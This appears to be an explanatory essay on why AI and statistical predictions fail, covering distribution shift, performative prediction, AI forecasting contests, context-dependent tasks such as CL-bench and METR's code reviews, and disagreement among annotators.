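The Challenge compared models with the actual outcomes and with a simple benchmark, but not with forecasts by people who knew the children, so its results don't show that such decisions are better left to a teacher, a judge or a social worker. Where researchers have compared formulas with experts in noisy fields, the formulas have usually done at least as well, as they did in Meehl's review. William Grove and colleagues confirmed this in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), which covered 136 studies in medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%.

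Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when interviews were part of the evidence, so interviewing people, as Lundberg and colleagues did, may not give experts an advantage. Experts can give a vivid story too much weight in a field where most of the variation is noise, whereas a formula weights each fact the same way every time. This may also be why a four-variable model came so close to the best of 160 entries.

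Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that using a model instead of judges to make bail decisions could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. Selective labels make this estimate less certain than a direct comparison would be, because nobody saw what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

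Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should overrule the formula. Bella's father's death was the same kind of news. A teacher who knew about it could have improved on a prediction made when she was nine, but so could a formula with an up-to-date record. The teacher's advantage would have come from newer information, which neither the teacher nor the formula could have had at the time of the original prediction.

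Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the decision, and whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one or an expert. For eviction, the best R² was about 0.05. A city that wants to prevent evictions would probably do better to help families when a landlord first files a case than to try to identify them six years earlier.

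## What happens when the world changes after training?

Even complete records describe the past. A model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, while the patients, borrowers or roads it deals with keep changing. The resulting mismatch between the training data and new data is called distribution shift. It can also arise between places, as when one hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients.

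### What can shift

Write x for what the model sees, such as a patient's symptoms, and y for the outcome, such as whether the patient is ill. The distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and shift means that

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

There are three standard cases:

- *The inputs change.* p(x) changes but p(y | x), the chance of each outcome given the input, stays the same. A hospital opens a children's ward, and a model fitted to adults meets patients unlike any in its data.
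- *An outcome becomes more or less common.* p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. After flu season, people with flu have the same symptoms as before, but fewer people have flu.
- *The relation between input and outcome changes.* p(y | x) itself changes for some other reason. A bank that starts forgiving missed payments will see fewer defaults among borrowers with identical records.

A change in how common an illness is can ruin a test that works exactly as before. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alarm for 80% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients:

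| | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

Accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.8% because the test is better at identifying healthy patients than sick ones, and healthy patients now make up a larger share of those tested. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would think the test had improved, even though its nurses were answering six false alarms for every real one.

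This kind of shift is fairly easy to repair. The test raises an alarm for 17% of patients in the first case and 11.4% in the second, and the hospital can work backwards from that figure without diagnosing anyone:

share ill = (share with alarms − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

For the second case this gives (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But the formula is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If a new disease with similar symptoms arrives, alarms increase and the formula overestimates how common the old disease is.

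### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels from people's searches. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg et al., 2009) describes how Google's engineers compared 50 million common searches with official US figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that tracked those figures best. On data held back from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, and they were available one to two weeks sooner.

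The model then badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring instead of winter. Google refitted it, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate at the peak was about twice the official figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

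Some of the chosen searches may have tracked winter rather than flu, a weakness already present in the training data. Lazer and colleagues also suspected Google's changes to its search engine, which had begun suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These changes probably led more healthy people to search for flu. If so, they changed the relation between searches and illness. Lazer and colleagues couldn't test this properly because Google hadn't released the 45 searches.

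They also compared Google's estimates with a simple projection from official figures that were two weeks old. Google's average error was 0.49 percentage points and the projection's was 0.31. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information, as long as the estimates were regularly corrected with recent official figures. Google added official data to its model in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates the following year.

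### The Epic sepsis model

Flu Trends could be checked against an official figure every week, but hospitals that bought a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, mostly had to rely on the seller's claims about its accuracy. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, had fitted its sepsis model to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

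In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

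Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so its rarity explains some of the false alarms but not most. At that rate, 38% of the alarms from the imaginary test above would be correct. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the move to a new hospital doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

The pandemic is a cleaner example. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and others found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of Covid-19 while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts were surely justified, since the remaining patients were sicker and Covid can lead to sepsis. Michigan still switched the alerts off in April 2020 because too many were spurious, according to Finlayson and colleagues in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Epic disputed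 the Michigan findings, but in 2022 the news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Google's search engine may have changed the behaviour that Google's flu model was measuring. A model's own predictions can also change what the model is trying to predict, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call performative prediction in their 2020 paper of that name. In their notation, a model with weights θ faces data from a distribution D(θ), so choosing a model also means choosing the data it will be judged on.

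Suppose a lender charges more interest when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. If the model predicts a default rate p, the actual rate is

q = 6% + 0.4 × p

Suppose 6% of a lender's borrowers default when it uses no model, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads it to raise interest rates enough to add 0.4 points to the default rate. A model trained on the original data predicts 6%, the lender raises its rates, and 8.4% default. The lender retrains on the new data and predicts 8.4%, and then 9.4% default. With further retraining, the default rate approaches 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome: 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable. They prove that retraining converges to one if the loss function is well behaved and predictions have a weak enough effect on outcomes. If each extra point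 of predicted risk in this example caused more than one extra point of defaults, every round of retraining would push the prediction further up.

At the stable point, the model is perfectly calibrated on the lender's records, although the lending policy caused four in ten of the defaults. The stable model is also less accurate than one that predicts no defaults at all. Its average squared error is 0.09. Predicting no defaults would keep interest low, so only 6% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.06.

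A useful prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Retraining the model on those records would teach it not to flag similar patients, even though the alerts help them.

### Waymo and the freeway closures

Driverless cars face smaller but constant changes, because a road that was open yesterday may be closed for construction tonight. On November 5, 2026, three robotaxis run by Waymo drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 11 the state's Department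 of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country.

Yet overall, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November.

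A driverless car can have a very good average safety record and still perform very poorly in rare situations. Finding out whether it does would take separate figures for those situations. Suppose that work zones and similar situations account for 1% of human drivers' injury crashes, and that a driverless car has five times as many injury crashes as human drivers there but 87% fewer everywhere else. Its crash rate relative to human drivers is then 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.13, or about 0.18, which is 82% fewer crashes. (The 1% and the factor of five are invented.) Freeways may also count for little in Waymo's average, because the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*).

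Crash counts also leave out near misses. The Route 101 incident injured nobody, so it would not have changed the 82% figure. But a few harmless entries into work zones don't show that the risk is low. If cars entered 15 work zones and hurt nobody, the chance of injury per entry could still be 18%, because a risk that high produces 15 harmless entries in a row about one time in 20. Driverless cars also share software, which may be why three of them made the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers' lapses are more scattered.

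Waymo knew about the problem with work zones before November. It had paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It made changes and resumed service, but the cars kept entering them. Closures differ in their cones, signs and lane layouts, so a fix that works on the recorded cases may not work on the next one. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

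The average still matters for policy, because if Waymo's freeway driving is anywhere near as safe as its driving overall, a ban that moves passengers into cars with human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. The argument for the ban is that a known fault that put road workers at risk persisted after an attempted fix.

### Forecasting contests

In 2026, AI became about as good as the best people at forecasting world events. The earlier examples suggest it should be bad at this, since every question concerns a time after the model's training.

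Metaculus is an online platform where people put probabilities on future events, and its Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. AI systems took the top two places in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgement in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by which time he was working with an AI forecasting company.

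Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. It combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, hides the professionals' answers from the bots, and picks the bot team by its results on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A bot score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for each season:

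| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equally good. In Metaculus's spring analysis, based on 99 questions, the plausible range for the bots' true score was −4.9 to +2.4. Individual professionals still have a slight edge. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

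ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had matched them in May on questions generated from data series such as share prices, where looking up numbers and calculating past frequencies helps a lot. By July, one company's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation.

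### Do fresh information and scored questions explain this?

Unlike the sepsis model, a forecasting bot searches the news before it answers, so its information is current even though its weights are old. Only its method of turning evidence into a probability has to keep working as the world changes. Forecasts are also easy to score once the outcome is known, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning.

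The forecasting company Mantic tested both explanations in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. It trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The reward was based on the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards confident guessing, but the Brier score rewards forecasts that match the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30.

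Scoring forecasts also avoids a problem with pass-or-fail rewards, which leave training with nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Eight forecasts are almost never identical, so some score better than others and training can reinforce those.

Mantic scored the models on questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest, on a scale where forecasting 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. With news research and some tools for building a forecast, the model began at 38.6, and training raised it to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Without research and tools, training added only 3 points, and the trained model stayed below the untrained one that had them. Current information and good tools therefore mattered more than training, though the experiment can't separate their effects. The result may also overstate the benefit of training, because the training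 questions ran to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so the model could have learned some news from the test period.

Other work partly supports both explanations. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a small model on prediction-market questions along with news headlines, and it matched or beat o1, a much stronger OpenAI model of the time. But *Curating the Future*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that training directly on questions generated from daily news made models worse until the questions were carefully selected. The company FutureSearch warns that models with more recent training may search better because their training data covers recent news, even if it doesn't include any outcomes.

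However, neither explanation accounts for the jump between 2025 and 2026. Bots were already using news summaries when they lost by 20 points, and the most successful systems up to March 2026 used general models that, as far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. The jump more likely came from better general models and better systems around them. Metaculus enters its own bots, which have used nearly the same simple prompt since 2024. One came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, so other people's more elaborate systems had evidently overtaken them.

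The questions also suit a model with old weights. Metaculus states in advance exactly what will count as a yes, and most of its contest questions resolve within a few months, often before much has changed. In the quarter before Mantic's test, only 18.8% of comparable questions resolved as yes. Forecasting 18.8% for every question would have scored 22.3, almost half the trained model's score. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

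Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by people, raises a related objection in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI tied to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market overreacts to news. In its example, which involves the US central bank, the firm's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The concern is fair, but one example can't establish how often this happens. The firm also points to Metaculus's professionals winning "by a large margin", but that stopped being true in spring.

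Forecasts over longer horizons would be a harder test, but their results take years to arrive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions and asks how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. One kind is conditional, such as whether a Democratic victory at the next election would make a stock market crash more likely. Only one party will win, so nobody will see what the market would have done under the other. Newer information cannot supply that missing outcome, just as it cannot show whether a refused borrower would have repaid the loan.

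## What happens when the right action depends on context?

Most work doesn't come with exact criteria for success, unlike questions on Metaculus, which publishes the conditions for a "yes" before anyone makes a forecast. Someone asked to tidy up the quarterly report may know that the finance director hates pie charts, and that in their office "tidy up" doesn't include changing the conclusions. In another office, the same request would call for different work. An AI system can get such a task wrong because nobody supplied the context, or because it had the context and didn't use it.

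### Why context is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but can't explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and a lot of professional skill seems to consist of it. An editor can tell that a paragraph is wrong for the magazine without knowing any rule it breaks.

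Even if people could write down all the facts, they might also have to write down which ones each action leaves unchanged. In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could plan with them. To prove that one person could phone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A programmer might need one such statement for every combination of fact and action, or up to 100,000 statements for 1,000 facts and 100 actions. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

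Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless an action changes them. But philosophers use "the frame problem" to mean a broader problem: a program has no ready-made list of the facts that bear on an action. Picking up the phone book doesn't normally affect the phone, but it does if the book is propping up the shelf that the phone stands on. A program can't check every fact for relevance, so it needs some way of telling which ones to skip.

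The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar objection to expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules collected from human experts. He argued that experts often don't follow rules at all, and that even when they can state their rules, they can't say how they know when one applies. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, recounts this objection and extends it to neural networks. It argues that training fixes a network's internal rules, so the network can't adapt to a new situation without slow retraining.

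That part of the argument no longer holds. A language model adapts to whatever is in its prompt without any change to its weights. It has also learned a great deal of unstated background knowledge from text written by people who share it, so it doesn't need to be told that looking up a phone number doesn't move the phone. Context specific to one conversation, organisation or project remains difficult, because the training data either don't contain it or contain thousands of conflicting versions from elsewhere.

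### Details that arrive one at a time

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects a model's work. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One instruction was an arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay making snowballs. The first piece is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Other pieces add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

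A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The model under test could reply however it liked. A wrong answer didn't end the conversation, so the model could try again after each new piece, and by the end it could have everything that was in the original instruction. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest:

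| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Writing commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column shows that splitting up the instruction lost hardly any information. But when the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks.

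Most of the loss was in reliability. The models could often still do the task, but users couldn't count on it. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared each model's good runs with its bad ones. The good runs (the 90th percentile) scored only 16% lower than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

The snowball problem shows how a conversation can go wrong. A model that hasn't been told about the melting will calculate that making 60 snowballs at 20 an hour takes three hours. Once told that 8 melt every hour, it should recalculate with a net rate of 12 an hour, which gives five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier answers instead of starting again. Two models that reasoned at length before answering, o3 and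 DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

One follow-up experiment separates the effect of missing information from the effect of the conversation itself. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got all the pieces in a single message and 59.1 when it got them one at a time. When the user restated every piece in a final message, the score rose only to 76.6. That final message held the same information as the single message, so the earlier messages must have caused the remaining 14-point gap. A user whose conversation has gone badly would probably do better to start a new conversation and put everything in the first message.

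The simulated user was rather unnatural, since few people reveal an arithmetic question one fact at a time, and the models had no warning that more details were coming. But in a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not a lack of capability. The high scores in the middle column support the claim that models can do the tasks themselves. However, working out what someone means from a series of messages is also a capability, and training can improve it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use a model as its own teacher. One copy sees all the information at once, another sees it spread over several messages,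 and training moves the second copy's answers towards the first's. Small models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The models in Laban and colleagues' experiment date from 2025 or earlier, but Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even leading models still had the gap.

### Rules in the documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model everything in the prompt, but the rules it must follow are somewhere in a long document. Agents in APEX-Agents, by contrast, have to find the right file themselves. For CL-bench, experts put together 500 sets of documents with content that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or a manual for a new product, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks.

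With them, the ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. Models did worst on tasks that required them to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment, solving about 12% of these.

In one task, the documents describe software for controlling delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called force_launch_override(). No such function exists, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it. But the safe plan it offered instead left out Safety_request_airspace(), which the manual requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

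An average CL-bench task has 16.6 criteria, and a model must meet all of them to solve it. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about 43% of such tasks (0.95^16.6). Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved about 23% of the tasks. So a low score mostly reflects work with a few things wrong, which may or may not matter to a particular user. For example, a log that correctly reports a missing event but omits the exact warning label required by the manual might be fine for a human reader but useless to a program that looks for that label.

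Zhong and colleagues also sorted the criteria by what they test. At least 55% test local rules, such as a required format, a compulsory check or a forbidden action, while 23% test facts and the rest were unclear. When a model failed a task by a single criterion, that criterion was a local rule three times out of four. About 77% of the rule criteria can't be inferred from the user's question, but nearly all can be traced to the documents, where someone reading only for the answer would miss them. This is close to the broader frame problem, because the difficulty is recognising which of the available facts apply.

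Everyday records are no easier. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes and activity logs. In one task, a book club plans a dinner over a long chat. The model has to work out the final date and venue, who is coming, and whether the plan meets the members' stated wishes, even though people keep changing their minds. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average across models was 13.8%. In group chats, models often confused who was who. Scores weren't strongly related to input length, whereas on CL-bench they fell as the input grew.

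Stronger models have come out since both tests. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose roughly tenfold between February and November 2026, so these results are a poor guide to the newest models' likely scores. The results are more useful for showing what kind of mistake models make.

### Code that passes its tests

Software projects have many unwritten standards, and their maintainers decide whether to accept proposed changes. Researchers can therefore compare an automatic check with the judgement of someone who knows the context.

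In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. The jobs had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to be added to its project. They estimated that the four that had passed would need another 26 minutes of work on average.

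One job was to write a function that cuts out part of a text by counting the characters a reader sees. This is hard because a computer may store a single emoji, such as a family of four, as several characters joined together. The short written request contained the function's name, its three required inputs, an instruction to handle emoji properly, and a link to a related function in the same project. The agent also had general instructions to search the project for context, run any formatting checks and test its work.

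| Requirement | Where the agent could find it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count visible characters, with three required inputs | The request | Met |
| Let negative numbers count back from the end | A convention of the programming language | Met |
| Follow the project's formatting rules | General instructions and the project's files | Not met |
| Include tests for all major parts | General instructions to test, and examples in the project | Not met |
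| Write documentation to the project's standard | Examples in the project | Not met |
| Keep the code short and reuse existing functions | The project's code | Not met |

The function passed all 26 of the developers' tests. Although the request didn't mention negative numbers, the agent handled them, presumably because JavaScript's built-in version does. Dreyfus thought machines would miss unwritten requirements like this one, but the agent met it because millions of programs follow the same convention. It was worse at following this project's own conventions. It wrote new code for counting characters when the project already had a function for that, and it added unnecessary input checks. METR estimated that a person could fix the submission in 15 minutes.

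METR's reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and they reviewed only 15 submissions. In a larger study, METR (2026), the reviewers were four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of 500 real software problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models, mixed with 47 fixes written by people that the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know who or what had written each one.

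The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much these judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the code.

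Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the original problem descriptions, code and tests came out of long exchanges between developers and don't always match, so a test may accept only one particular solution when others would also work. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found only one such case among the 27 problems for which they looked at failed submissions.

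Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 and the newest model in the study, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so models were getting better at meeting unwritten standards as well as at passing tests. Maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than the automatic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best when they were released, so there is no good evidence that the gap is widening.

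### Would more access fix it?

A natural reply is that these systems lack information, not ability. A new employee also does poor work at first, and improves by reading old files, remembering past mistakes and learning what colleagues like. On this argument, a model given the same information would do as well.

Access is certainly necessary, as the score of under 1% on CL-bench without documents shows. But it isn't enough.

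All ten models tested on CL-bench were given every document in the prompt, but each failed more than three quarters of the tasks. METR's agent in 2025 had access to the whole project and the internet, and was told to look for context. METR's staff had checked that its tasks needed no private knowledge.

Zhong and colleagues tested the reply more directly. On CL-bench, none of the twelve published methods they tried for finding, reorganising or checking information raised GPT-5.1's score by more than one point. This suggests that finding the material wasn't what held the model back. Since the model already had the full documents, the result doesn't show that search tools are useless to a system that lacks the documents.

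Scores rose when Zhong and colleagues had each model list every rule in the documents that its answer would have to follow, write a draft, check the draft against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1 improved from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the small open model Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. Lists made for other tasks lowered scores below their starting points, so the benefit came from the rules themselves, not the extra work.

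GPT-5.1's lists covered 94.4% of the rule criteria, which it never saw. It could therefore find nearly all the rules when told to look for them, yet it still failed more than 70% of the tasks when given the list. The all-or-nothing scoring partly explains this, and a list can mention a rule without stating it precisely enough. But following a dozen rules at once is evidently a separate difficulty from finding them.

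Evidence on memory is more limited. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve with experience by giving them sequences of related tasks. The leading systems did improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average reward, 0.196, when it learned from material kept in its prompt. The same model did no better in Claude Code, a full coding agent, where it scored 0.185 and cost more.

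Examples of good work aren't always enough either, even for recent models. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of charts in Epoch AI's house style and still produced a cluttered one. The standard for what counts as cluttered is the sort Polanyi had in mind, since a designer can follow it without being able to state it, and it isn't written down in any file.

Employees mostly learn such standards from feedback. A maintainer who rejects a submission usually says why, and METR notes that human developers can revise their work, while the agents had a single attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Feedback would put some of the maintainers' tacit knowledge into words. However, it would reach the agent over several messages, after the agent had committed to an answer, and Laban and colleagues' models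 did badly under those conditions.

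## What happens when people disagree about the right answer?

Feedback can teach an agent an unwritten standard only if the people giving the feedback share that standard. In METR's larger study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted. On questions such as whether a joke is offensive, people may know the full context and still disagree, and no further information would settle it. But training usually needs one answer per example, so developers have to turn many opinions into one.

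### Majority labels

Suppose 60% of people find a post offensive and 40% don't. A model trained on every annotator's label would learn to predict 60%, as with the bank complaints. But developers usually take a majority vote first. The post then gets the single label "offensive", just as it would if everyone had found it offensive, and the model minimizes its loss by predicting 100%. In testing, "not offensive" counts as an error, although 40% of people would agree with it.

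The vote may also miss the majority's view. If 40% of people find this post inoffensive, at least two of three randomly chosen annotators will find it inoffensive 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352). The vote would then record the minority's opinion as the truth.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A small language model trained on the majority labels matched the majority label on 80% of test posts where the annotators had agreed and 58% where they hadn't. On posts where the annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the model's average confidence was 71% when it got the majority label wrong.

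The fall to 58% makes the model look worse than it is. When annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random from the three matches the majority only 67% of the time, so we shouldn't expect any model to reach 80%. The model's overconfidence is more worrying, because a moderator can't tell from its predictions that people disagreed.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of these splits. The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hate speech or merely offensive, 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same things but applied different standards for what counts as hate speech.

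However, some disagreement is only apparent. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and marked which differing answers were equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Majority labels also work well on clear cases, as *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found for sexism.

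In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of disagreement. They took people's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations and fitted a short set of rules to each annotator's ratings. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Others had run into a gap in the instructions, which didn't specify whether changing the subject is a safe way to respond to a harmful remark. Clearer instructions could fix both problems.

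Other differences followed age or education. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot later talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials found the chatbot's response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. A clearer instruction would make these labels consistent too, but only by favoring one group's judgment over the other's.

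### Beliefs behind the labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, including "Where is white history month?" Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find these five posts less racist (r = −0.57). Scores on the scale account for about a third of the variation between annotators (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

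Race itself made less difference. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 on average and white participants rated them 3.59. A developer who balances a panel by race could still choose members who mostly share the same beliefs.

More conservative participants also tended to rate posts in African American English as more offensive, although these posts contained no prejudice or swearing. Software can inherit such patterns. Perspective API, a popular tool for detecting toxic language, gave anti-Black posts scores closer to the ratings of participants who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs.

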